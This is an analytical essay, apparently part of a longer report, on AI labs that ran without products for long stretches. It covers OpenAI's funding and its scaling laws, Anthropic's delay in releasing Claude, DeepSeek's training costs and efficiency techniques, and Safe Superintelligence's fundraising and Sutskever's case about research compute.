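OpenAI LP had about 100 employees and no plans to sell anything. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that, for the time being, its staff would be most useful working only on new technology, not on commercial products. They hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI.

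Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times all the cash the nonprofit ever raised. Microsoft was not going to give away that much money, as Fortune (2025) points out, and the new structure gave it a share of future profits. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so much of its money would presumably come back as payments for computing.

Explaining the deal, Brockman acknowledged that the obvious way to cover OpenAI's costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called the billion dollars petty cash compared with what the lab would need.

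### Scaling laws

In 2017, OpenAI justified its need for more compute mostly with its work on games and robots, and language was a side project. When Altman updated Musk in December 2018, he listed language after Dota and a robot hand, and he hoped that within a year OpenAI's programs could write short stories and hold a decent conversation. The money OpenAI raised for games and robots then had its greatest effect on its language research, partly because of what its researchers learned about language models in 2019.

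Researchers score a language model by how badly it predicts the next word in text it has not seen. They call this score the loss, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers trained many models of different sizes, on different amounts of text, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. For compute, the rule they published in January 2020 was roughly:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

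Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by about 21%. These gains look small for so much added compute, but they continued over many powers of ten without flattening out, provided the model and its training text grew together. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws.

Scaling laws gave a lab a valuable forecast to show investors. The lab could train a few small models cheaply, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a model 100 times more expensive before buying the chips. DeepMind had no such forecast during the months when it was failing at Pong. But the forecast covered only the loss, and researchers could not predict which skills a lower loss would bring without building the large model.

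GPT-2 came out in February 2019, a few weeks before OpenAI created its for-profit arm. GPT-3 followed in 2020.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Calculations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 2 × 10^21 (outside estimate) |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |

Training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so training took about 3.15 × 10^23 calculations. OpenAI did not publish the compute for GPT-2, so the estimate for that model could be several times too high or too low, but GPT-3 clearly took more than 100 times as much.

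The scaling law predicts that this increase would lower the loss by about 22%. In practice, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or write a plausible news article after seeing a few examples, with no further training.

A training run of 10^26 calculations is about 320 times larger than GPT-3's. At the rental price and chip speed that put the cost of the larger run at $250 million, training GPT-3 would now cost about $800,000. OpenAI used older, slower chips, and outside estimates at the time put the cost at several million dollars. This was an unusually large experiment in 2020, but a lab with a billion dollars from Microsoft could easily afford it, along with many failed attempts.

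In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an interface that let outside developers send text to its models, including GPT-3, and pay for the replies. Its customers built the finished applications, but OpenAI now had paying users and a service to keep running, 15 months after announcing that it would focus exclusively on new technology.

### Anthropic's two years without a product

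Many of the people behind GPT-3 left soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) credits several members of its founding team with working out the scaling laws and then leading the effort to train GPT-3. Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that at least eleven former OpenAI employees were at Anthropic by June.

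Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it emphasized commercial products too much and safety too little, according to Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. Amodei told Kahn that at the start they had no idea how, when or under what conditions they would make money.

Investors funded Anthropic before it had a product. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a first large round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, and Amodei told the backers to expect research in the near term. A second round of $580 million followed in April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 people. That announcement described work on making models steerable and understanding how they work inside, and mentioned no product.

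Anthropic had raised $704 million in all, and $500 million of it came from FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. Anthropic already had the money, and the FTX estate later sold most of its stake to other investors. If FTX had failed eight months earlier, Anthropic would have had at most $204 million from its other backers.

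All three early labs drew on a small circle of wealthy people interested in AGI. Tallinn backed DeepMind and Anthropic, and Musk backed DeepMind and OpenAI. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, who had donated to OpenAI through a foundation and a firm, both put money into Anthropic. Such backers will wait years for revenue, but a lab has few alternatives if one of them withdraws, as OpenAI learned when Musk did.

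Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo describes a staff of about 50 in awe of a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Amodei worried that releasing it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so Anthropic kept it for safety research instead. A few months after his decision, in November, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began.

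Claude went on sale in March 2023. Anthropic explained at the time that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had shrunk, so a release would do less to speed up AI progress. Amodei later gave an interviewer the same reason, saying that once someone else had started the arms race, "now we can release our model" (Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*). At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the delay lasted roughly six months and had real commercial consequences.

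Neither explanation involves money, but Anthropic would have needed customers before long. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3, released that March, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. The $704 million would have paid for two runs at $300 million each, with little left for experiments. Amodei expected later models to cost far more.

Anthropic's fundraising changed at once. In its next round, a few months after the launch, it promoted improvements to its chat and developer products, such as letting customers submit hundreds of pages at a time. A partner at Spark Capital who specializes in growing software companies joined the board. Anthropic still had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023. Two years later Kahn counted about 2,300, and the company was hiring what he calls an army of salespeople, support engineers and marketers.

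### What $5.3 billion bought

Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT. It calls the two companies "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier. Radical has a reason to favor this view, since it lists stakes in 15 companies that build AI models and ends its article by inviting founders of new labs to get in touch.

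The sum is small by today's standards. It is less than Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026, and it would rent a gigawatt of data center capacity for about four and a half months.

Most of the money came from investors who expected a return. Subtracting Anthropic's $704 million from Radical's total leaves about $4.6 billion for OpenAI, and the $137 million in donations is only 3% of that. OpenAI had raised about $1.2 billion in cash by the time Microsoft first invested. If Radical's total is right, OpenAI raised about $3.4 billion later, much of it probably after it started selling access to GPT-3.

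GPT-3 is good evidence that a small lab without products could lead the field. OpenAI had about 100 employees when it set up the for-profit arm that paid for the model, and outsiders could use GPT-3 and judge its quality. Google had far more chips, about 170 times as many as OpenAI in 2017 by Sutskever's estimate, but did not build such a model first, so a shortage of chips was not what held it back. OpenAI's researchers were more confident than their rivals that a much larger model would be worth building, and they had few other demands on their attention.

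The evidence from Anthropic is weaker. Nobody outside the company could test its 2022 version of Claude, so we have only Anthropic's word that it was at the frontier. Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model when it came out, is stronger evidence of skill, but by then Anthropic had been selling products for a year and had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google.

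Anthropic hardly started from scratch, though Radical also describes both labs that way. Its founders had learned to train very large models at OpenAI, with Microsoft's funding, and brought skills that a small lab would otherwise have to learn through failed runs. A new lab has the same advantage if its founders come from a leading company, but talent alone does not provide it.

Withholding Claude hurt Anthropic's business more than its research. The company lost the early lead with consumers to OpenAI, and Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost it billions of dollars, but it still built one of the best models within two years. It seems a lab can survive without customers for a while if its investors stay patient.

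Having customers also increased OpenAI's need for money. Altman testified that after ChatGPT the company needed much more compute, both for research and to serve the public, and that it had raised about $175 billion in total (*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). These two cases don't show how long a lab could stay at the frontier on investors' money alone, because neither lab tried for long. OpenAI began selling products 16 months after GPT-2, and Anthropic about a year after it trained Claude.

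## DeepSeek: a small team funded by a hedge fund

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, China, ran for about three years with no outside investors and hardly any revenue. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computers to choose its trades. He set up DeepSeek in 2023, and High-Flyer paid for all of it until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

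In 2021 High-Flyer also put about 1 billion yuan ($155 million) into a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s for its own AI research. The United States restricted sales of those chips to China in October 2022, so DeepSeek began with access to a cluster that a Chinese rival starting in 2023 could no longer legally buy.

Liang showed little interest in revenue at first. In 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek priced its models slightly above cost, and that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek let anyone download its models, and its free chat app, which had no ads, topped Apple's US download chart in January 2025. Judging by the growth figures in The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, its revenue for all of 2025 was only about $7 million, as much as OpenAI took in every hour and a half in the third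 quarter of 2026.

Liang said he mostly hired recent graduates of leading Chinese universities and doctoral students near the end of their degrees, and that nobody on the team behind the lab's V2 model had come back from abroad. Staff could use the cluster for their own ideas without asking permission. DeepSeek's researchers mostly taught themselves to train very large models, with the help of published papers, whereas Anthropic's founders had learned at OpenAI.

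The company is still small. It had about 300 employees in September 2026 and had just announced 150 openings, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). Rivals including ByteDance and Xiaomi had recently hired away some of its researchers. 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, reports that the new jobs include work on server software and the computing systems behind AI agents. A lab needs this kind of engineering once it has customers.

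### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and published the cost of the final training run in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The lab used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
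| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure became famous the next month. Investors worried that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. But DeepSeek had stated that the total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The $2 an hour is also an assumed rental price, since the chips were in DeepSeek's own cluster.

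The number is believable. Assuming six calculations per token for each of the 37 billion parameters V3 uses at a time, the main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. Divided by the chip-hours, that is about 34% of the H800's peak speed, near the top of the range Denain and Wu assumed for large runs.

In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. That spending would be almost 300 times the cost of the V3 run, which used about 4% of those chips.

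The Information later reported a much smaller figure for a single year. According to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, it found that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025. Both figures can be right, because SemiAnalysis counted servers that two companies had built up over several years. SemiAnalysis was also estimating from outside, while The Information had sources who knew the company's accounts. Even on the lower figure, a training run of V3's size would have taken only about 3% of the year's spending.

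### How DeepSeek saved compute

The low cost of V3's final training run still needs an explanation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on a similar amount of text using about 30.8 million H100 chip-hours. DeepSeek used about one-eleventh as many hours, on chips with slower connections between them, and V3 did better than Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

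**Mixture of experts.** A conventional model uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek instead split most of V3's parameters into many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to eight of them. As a result, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A conventional model of the same size would need about 18 times as many calculations. The actual saving is smaller, since a conventional model could match V3's quality with fewer than 671 billion parameters.

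The method works badly if the router keeps choosing the same favorites, because the chips that hold the other experts then sit idle. Most developers add a penalty for uneven loads, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bias:

chosen experts = the eight with the highest (score + bias)

After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. The model still weights their answers by the original scores, so balancing the load interferes less with learning.

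Experts are also spread across different machines, and moving tokens between them takes time. With V3's design, this communication would have taken about as long as the calculation. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the traffic to run while the chips were calculating. They wrote much of the software for this themselves.

**Multi-head latent attention** mainly saves memory when the model answers users. To generate the next token, a language model uses stored data about all the earlier ones. For each token, a standard model with V3's dimensions would store a key (for judging whether the token is relevant) and a value (the information to pass on) in each of its 128 "attention heads." Each key and value is 128 numbers long, so every layer would store 32,768 numbers per token.

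V3 instead stores one compressed set of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record position, and computes the keys and values from these when needed. The total, 576, is about one fifty-seventh as many. Most rivals already shared keys and values among groups of heads, so DeepSeek's advantage over them was smaller. According to Liang, the idea came from a young researcher who was curious about how attention designs had changed, and a team took several months to make it work.

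**Low-precision arithmetic.** Most labs trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory for those numbers. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so when a group of numbers is scaled to fit, one unusually large value can wipe out the detail in the rest. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, which limited the effect of an outlier to its own group, and kept sensitive steps at higher precision.

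In trials on smaller models, the 8-bit version's loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. The $5.6 million omits the cost of trials like these. DeepSeek trained models of two sizes for about a trillion tokens, the larger similar to V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. One run at the larger size takes about 4% of the compute of V3's main run, and the comparison also needs a 16-bit run, so this experiment probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

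In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier without explaining how it was made.

DeepSeek started from V3's base model and used reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program could check, such as math and coding. This saved the cost of human graders and of a separate model trained to imitate them. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and the training software compared every answer with its group:

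advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely. The usual method trains a second large network to estimate the expected reward. DeepSeek used the group's average reward instead, so it had no second network to store or update.

On a hard high school math competition, the model's score rose from about 16% to more than 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released version, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples the model wrote. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 on 512 H800s, on top of the cost of V3. It also disclosed using A100s for preparatory experiments on smaller models.

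### The V4 family and how far it trails

DeepSeek's next generation of models came out in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained each on more than twice as much text as V3.

DeepSeek mainly aimed to reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. V4 further compresses the information it stores about earlier tokens, so with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculations per token that the earlier V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for this stored information. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek trained separate models to specialize in areas such as math and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

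The main training of V4-Pro took roughly 10^25 calculations, about three times V3's. At V3's efficiency and the same $2 an hour, it would have cost about $16 million. That is a rough guess, since DeepSeek may have used other chips.

DeepSeek's researchers estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. DeepSeek then updated the V4 family several times and in September released V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. It beat the much larger V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index at about a quarter of the price per token, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, found that early outside tests pointed to an advantage in price rather than a clear lead in ability.

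How far V4.1 Flash trails depends heavily on the test. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, another collection of tests. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a gap of 3%. Early in the year, the gap between the best Chinese and American models was 15%.

DeepSeek looks much weaker on v5, the current version of the Artificial Analysis index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced v5 on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 46. DeepSeek's October update, V4.1 Flash 1017, therefore scored at most 46. Three weeks later, the top of the table had changed again, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

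| Model | Lab | Score on index v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 46 or less |

The move to v5 widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. A model can do well on public questions because its training data included them or similar ones, so the wider gap is some evidence that the older tests overstated the ability of open models. But Artificial Analysis also added new coding and science tests, and the open models may be weaker at those. Second Thoughts had already argued that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use, and the v5 result fits that view.

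DeepSeek is much closer to the leaders on value for money. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* reports that the model costs $0.26 per task to run, compared with $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. The tasks come from different versions of the index, so the hundredfold difference is approximate.

### Outside money and a real business

Liang stopped relying on High-Flyer alone in 2026. DeepSeek began its first outside funding round in April and closed it in June at about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). He put in 20 billion yuan himself. Most of the other investors hold their shares through a partnership he controls, have no votes and can't sell for five years, according to 黄.

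A second round of about the same size followed, valuing DeepSeek at 500 billion yuan before the new money. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom among the backers in official records from November. DeepSeek has also hired a bank to prepare for a stock-market listing in Shanghai.

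The accounts explain why a lab with such a rich owner wanted the money. These are the figures 张 relays, in yuan:

| | All of 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion | 11 billion |
| Revenue | about 48 million | 475 million |
| Net loss | 935 million | 715 million |

DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) on infrastructure in seven months, about nine times as much as in the whole of the previous year. Revenue covered 4% of that. The loss is far smaller than the spending, presumably because the company bought many of the chips outright and its accounts spread their cost over several years. The spending comes to some $230 million a month. Anthropic's monthly compute bill in the first half of 2026 was about six times as large, though the two companies may not count the same things.

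DeepSeek's revenue is growing quickly and reached a yearly rate of $1 billion after a price rise, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. The rise more than doubled V4-Pro's price, to between $1.98 and $3.96 per million tokens of output, while Claude Opus 5 cost $25. Access sold to developers still earned a gross margin of 82.9%. Some of that margin comes from the techniques that made V3 cheap, which lower the cost of serving a model by using fewer chips per answer.

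So DeepSeek no longer counts as a product-free lab. 黄 argues that it isn't really short of money, since investors are competing to get in, and that the harder problem is raising capital while Liang keeps control. Still, Liang's fund could pay for V3 and R1, and he chose to bring in outside money when compute spending passed $1 billion a year.

### Chips under export controls

After the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia made the H800 for that market, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The US banned its sale to China too in October 2023. DeepSeek's work on communication between machines was partly a response to the slower connections. Liang said in 2024 that Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their model designs and their use of data were each about half as efficient.

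To get more compute, Chinese labs can use chips they already own, buy Chinese ones, rent servers from other companies or rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. DeepSeek both buys chips and rents servers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers further training of the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend machines, so Chinese hardware can do at least that part of the work, though the paper doesn't show which chips DeepSeek itself used. There are also accusations of smuggling. In February 2026 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules barred from China.

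A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts renting chips abroad. Operators now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of its rented servers are abroad, so the rule could reduce its computing power a lot or hardly at all. The rule doesn't affect the chips DeepSeek already has in China. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centers there, and as investors they may matter more to DeepSeek for their computing capacity than for their cash.

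### Skill or a rich owner?

Admirers see DeepSeek as proof that skill can make up for scarce chips. Its V3 model is strong evidence for this, because outsiders could download and test it, and the arithmetic behind its cost holds up. Other labs have also built on DeepSeek's inventions. Moonshot based its Kimi K2 model on V3's design, and many others adopted the reinforcement learning method behind R1.

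Skeptics point out that High-Flyer had bought 10,000 good chips before the ban and could pay for years of experiments without anyone else's approval. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that training a model to reason would work, so it didn't have to bet on an unproven idea.

Some of its rivals go further and accuse DeepSeek of distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of this, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had traced more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, about 1% of the number it attributed to MiniMax. DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models but said that the web text they trained V3 on contained many answers from those models. Copying can't easily explain R1, since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. It may have helped with V3, but outsiders have no good way to measure how much.

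Both sides are partly right. Skill better explains why the final run was cheap, and Liang's money explains how DeepSeek could afford to find out which run to do. If SemiAnalysis is right about the $1.6 billion in servers, DeepSeek used resources on the scale of a well-funded neolab's for that search, and it also had an unusually good team.

The events of 2026 are evidence against the idea that skill can replace chips at the very top. DeepSeek still has much of the staff that built V3 and many times more money, yet it is at least 19 points behind the leader on the current index. Export controls may account for part of that gap. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so a lab with several times as many chips can use them too.

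## Safe Superintelligence: no release since its founding in 2024

Ilya Sutskever, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It has about 50 employees, roughly $8 billion from investors and no revenue. In almost two and a half years it has not released a model, a paper or a demonstration. Outsiders therefore cannot check what it has achieved, as they can with DeepSeek, whose small team publishes its models and methods.

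SSI has tried to do without products more strictly than any other lab. Anthropic had a product about two years after its founding, and SSI has already gone longer than that without one. OpenAI went four and a half years without one, but on much less money. SSI has raised more than 150 times what OpenAI spent in 2018.

### One goal and one product

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Six months earlier he had helped remove Altman as chief executive, and Altman had returned within days. Gross had led AI projects at Apple, and Levy had worked with Sutskever at OpenAI.

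On its website, Safe Superintelligence promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence," meaning an AI far more capable than people. The founders call this a "straight shot," with no lesser products along the way. They wrote that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure, but didn't describe the model. The Information wrote a mock advertisement for investors who could accept "the total absence of any business plan."

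Plenty of investors could.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel and NFDG |
| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks led the round |
| July 2026 | about $5 billion, by press reports | not disclosed | Nvidia |

SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold between the first two rounds, although it had shown the public nothing in between.

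Sources disagree about how much Safe Superintelligence has raised, partly because Nvidia never stated what it paid, calling its investment only "substantial" (Nvidia, 2026). According to Verdict, Bloomberg put the investment at $5 billion. Adding the two earlier rounds gives $8 billion. FutureSearch, a company that publishes forecasts, gives the same total in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

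The rival figure of $7 billion comes from PitchBook, a database of private companies. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites PitchBook for "more than $7 billion" and lists Nvidia among the backers. But 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) reports that PitchBook's $7 billion was the total before the Nvidia deal. In that case SSI would have raised about $12 billion. It would also have had to raise $4 billion without anyone reporting a round in the eight months after November 2025, when Sutskever gave the total as $3 billion.

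Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also gives $7 billion, but that total includes about $5 billion from Nvidia, which leaves only $2 billion for all other investors. So $8 billion fits the known rounds best, if Bloomberg was right about Nvidia.

The number of employees is just as approximate. Globes reports more than 50, and 智东西 found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer. If it has 50 employees, SSI has raised about $160 million per employee.

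In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta at the end of June. Sutskever told staff and investors in a message that he was taking over as chief executive, and that SSI had the compute and the team and "we know what to do" (Safe Superintelligence, *Updates*, 2025).

Gross had seen SSI's research, so his departure is some evidence of how promising it was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later raised this with Sutskever, who replied that the offer had let Gross turn his stake into money soon, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Gross evidently did not think a breakthrough was close and valuable enough to make him stay. But plenty of people would take a large sum now over a stake that might end up worthless, and outsiders don't know whether Meta made similar offers to the rest of the staff.

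### Sutskever's case on research compute

Sutskever explained SSI's strategy at length in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Asked how SSI could tell good ideas from bad ones without the compute other labs have, he said the difference in compute was smaller than it looked.

SSI had raised $3 billion, and other companies had raised far more. But Ilya Sutskever said those companies use much of their compute for inference, need a big staff of engineers and salespeople, and have some of their researchers work on product features. He said that when you compare what is left for research, "the difference becomes a lot smaller."

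Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. SSI had raised less than that in total. Sutskever replied that OpenAI has to spread its research compute over many projects and several kinds of data, so "it becomes fragmented."

He never said how much SSI spends in a year, so this estimate assumes that the $3 billion had to last three years and all of it went to compute, which gives SSI $1 billion a year. OpenAI's compute budget for 2025, including inference, was about $17 billion, based on Epoch AI's figures. On that assumption, OpenAI had about 17 times as much to spend on compute in total, but only five or six times as much for research if Patel's figure is right.

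So Sutskever was right that leaving out inference narrows the gap a lot. For fragmentation to account for the rest, OpenAI would have had to split its research compute among five or six equal programs, so that each got no more than SSI had. This is plausible, since OpenAI was working on text, images, video, voice and coding agents at the time. But if one program starts to look promising, OpenAI can move chips to it from the others, and SSI has no such reserve.

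Epoch AI estimates that research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, which would be about $8.5 billion. If research gets the same share of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, it will get about $25 billion.

| | 2025, Patel's estimate | 2025, Epoch AI's estimates | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI's total funding | $3 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| SSI's yearly budget over three years | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2.7 billion |
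| OpenAI's research compute per year | $5–6 billion | about $8.5 billion | about $25 billion |
| OpenAI's advantage | 5 to 6 times | 8 to 9 times | about 9 times |

Nvidia's $5 billion therefore did little more than stop SSI from falling further behind. Without it, SSI would have $1 billion a year against OpenAI's $25 billion. The table overstates SSI's resources because it leaves out salaries and anything the lab spent before 2026.

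Anthropic complicates Sutskever's argument because it has many customers and still uses most of its compute for research. Downing's estimate implies that Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, equal to three-quarters of the total SSI has raised.

Comparing chip counts gives much the same result. At $2.25 an hour, $2.7 billion a year would rent about 135,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, or about 870,000 for research if half were used for that. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs in that comparison, had about 615,000 in all.

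### Where the Nvidia deal leaves SSI

In the July 2026 announcement, Nvidia promised SSI access to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, which would raise SSI's compute about tenfold. The increase should come within 12 months, according to 智东西.

Nobody has published how much compute SSI had before the deal, so it is hard to know how large a tenfold increase is, but SSI's funding allows a rough guess. Suppose SSI is prepared to spend $4 billion a year after the increase, which would exhaust its total funding in two years, and the new chips do twice as much work per dollar as the old ones. Then its earlier compute would have cost about $800 million a year. That is close to the $1 billion in the table, though either assumption could easily be wrong.

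FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have about 0.25 gigawatts of capacity in 2028, the second most among the six neolabs it follows. That is roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, about 0.2 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Newer chips do more computation with the same power, so comparing gigawatts slightly understates the computing capacity SSI would have in 2028.

The $8 billion SSI has raised is not enough to buy that much capacity outright. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a quarter of a gigawatt would cost about $9.5 billion. Renting it would cost $3.5 billion a year at $14 billion per gigawatt, so the $8 billion would last a little over two years, even if SSI had not yet spent any of it.

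Sutskever expects the research to take longer than that. He told Patel that AI able to learn as well as people, and then surpass them, was 5 to 20 years away, which means late 2030 at the earliest. Unless the research goes faster than he expects, SSI will need more money from investors, or something to sell, before it finishes.

On how SSI would make money, he said that "the answer to that question will reveal itself."

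### Ideas against chips

Sutskever's argument depends partly on the size of SSI's budget and partly on his view that the field has entered a period in which new ideas matter more than chips.

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Scaling laws gave companies a low-risk way to invest, so they all took the same approach, and he thinks there are now more companies than ideas. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do. So he expects a return to research, "just with big computers."

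The breakthroughs he cites needed few chips. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton used two GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the modern boom in AI. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used no more than 64 GPUs for any experiment, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. He said one could argue that even OpenAI's o1, whose development he began, was not "the most compute-heavy thing in the world."

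Sutskever argued almost the opposite in 2017, when he was pressing OpenAI to buy far more GPUs. The two views are compatible if research needs a minimum amount of compute that OpenAI lacked in 2017 and SSI has now. He made a similar point to Patel, saying that people in the 1990s had good ideas but their computers were too small to convince anyone. Today's computers are large enough, he said, that researchers may not need much more computing power to prove an idea.

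Patel objected to the transformer example because researchers adopted the transformer gradually, as they tested it at larger scales. He said a lab with 50 ideas has to find out which one is the next transformer and which will fail when scaled up. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was correct.

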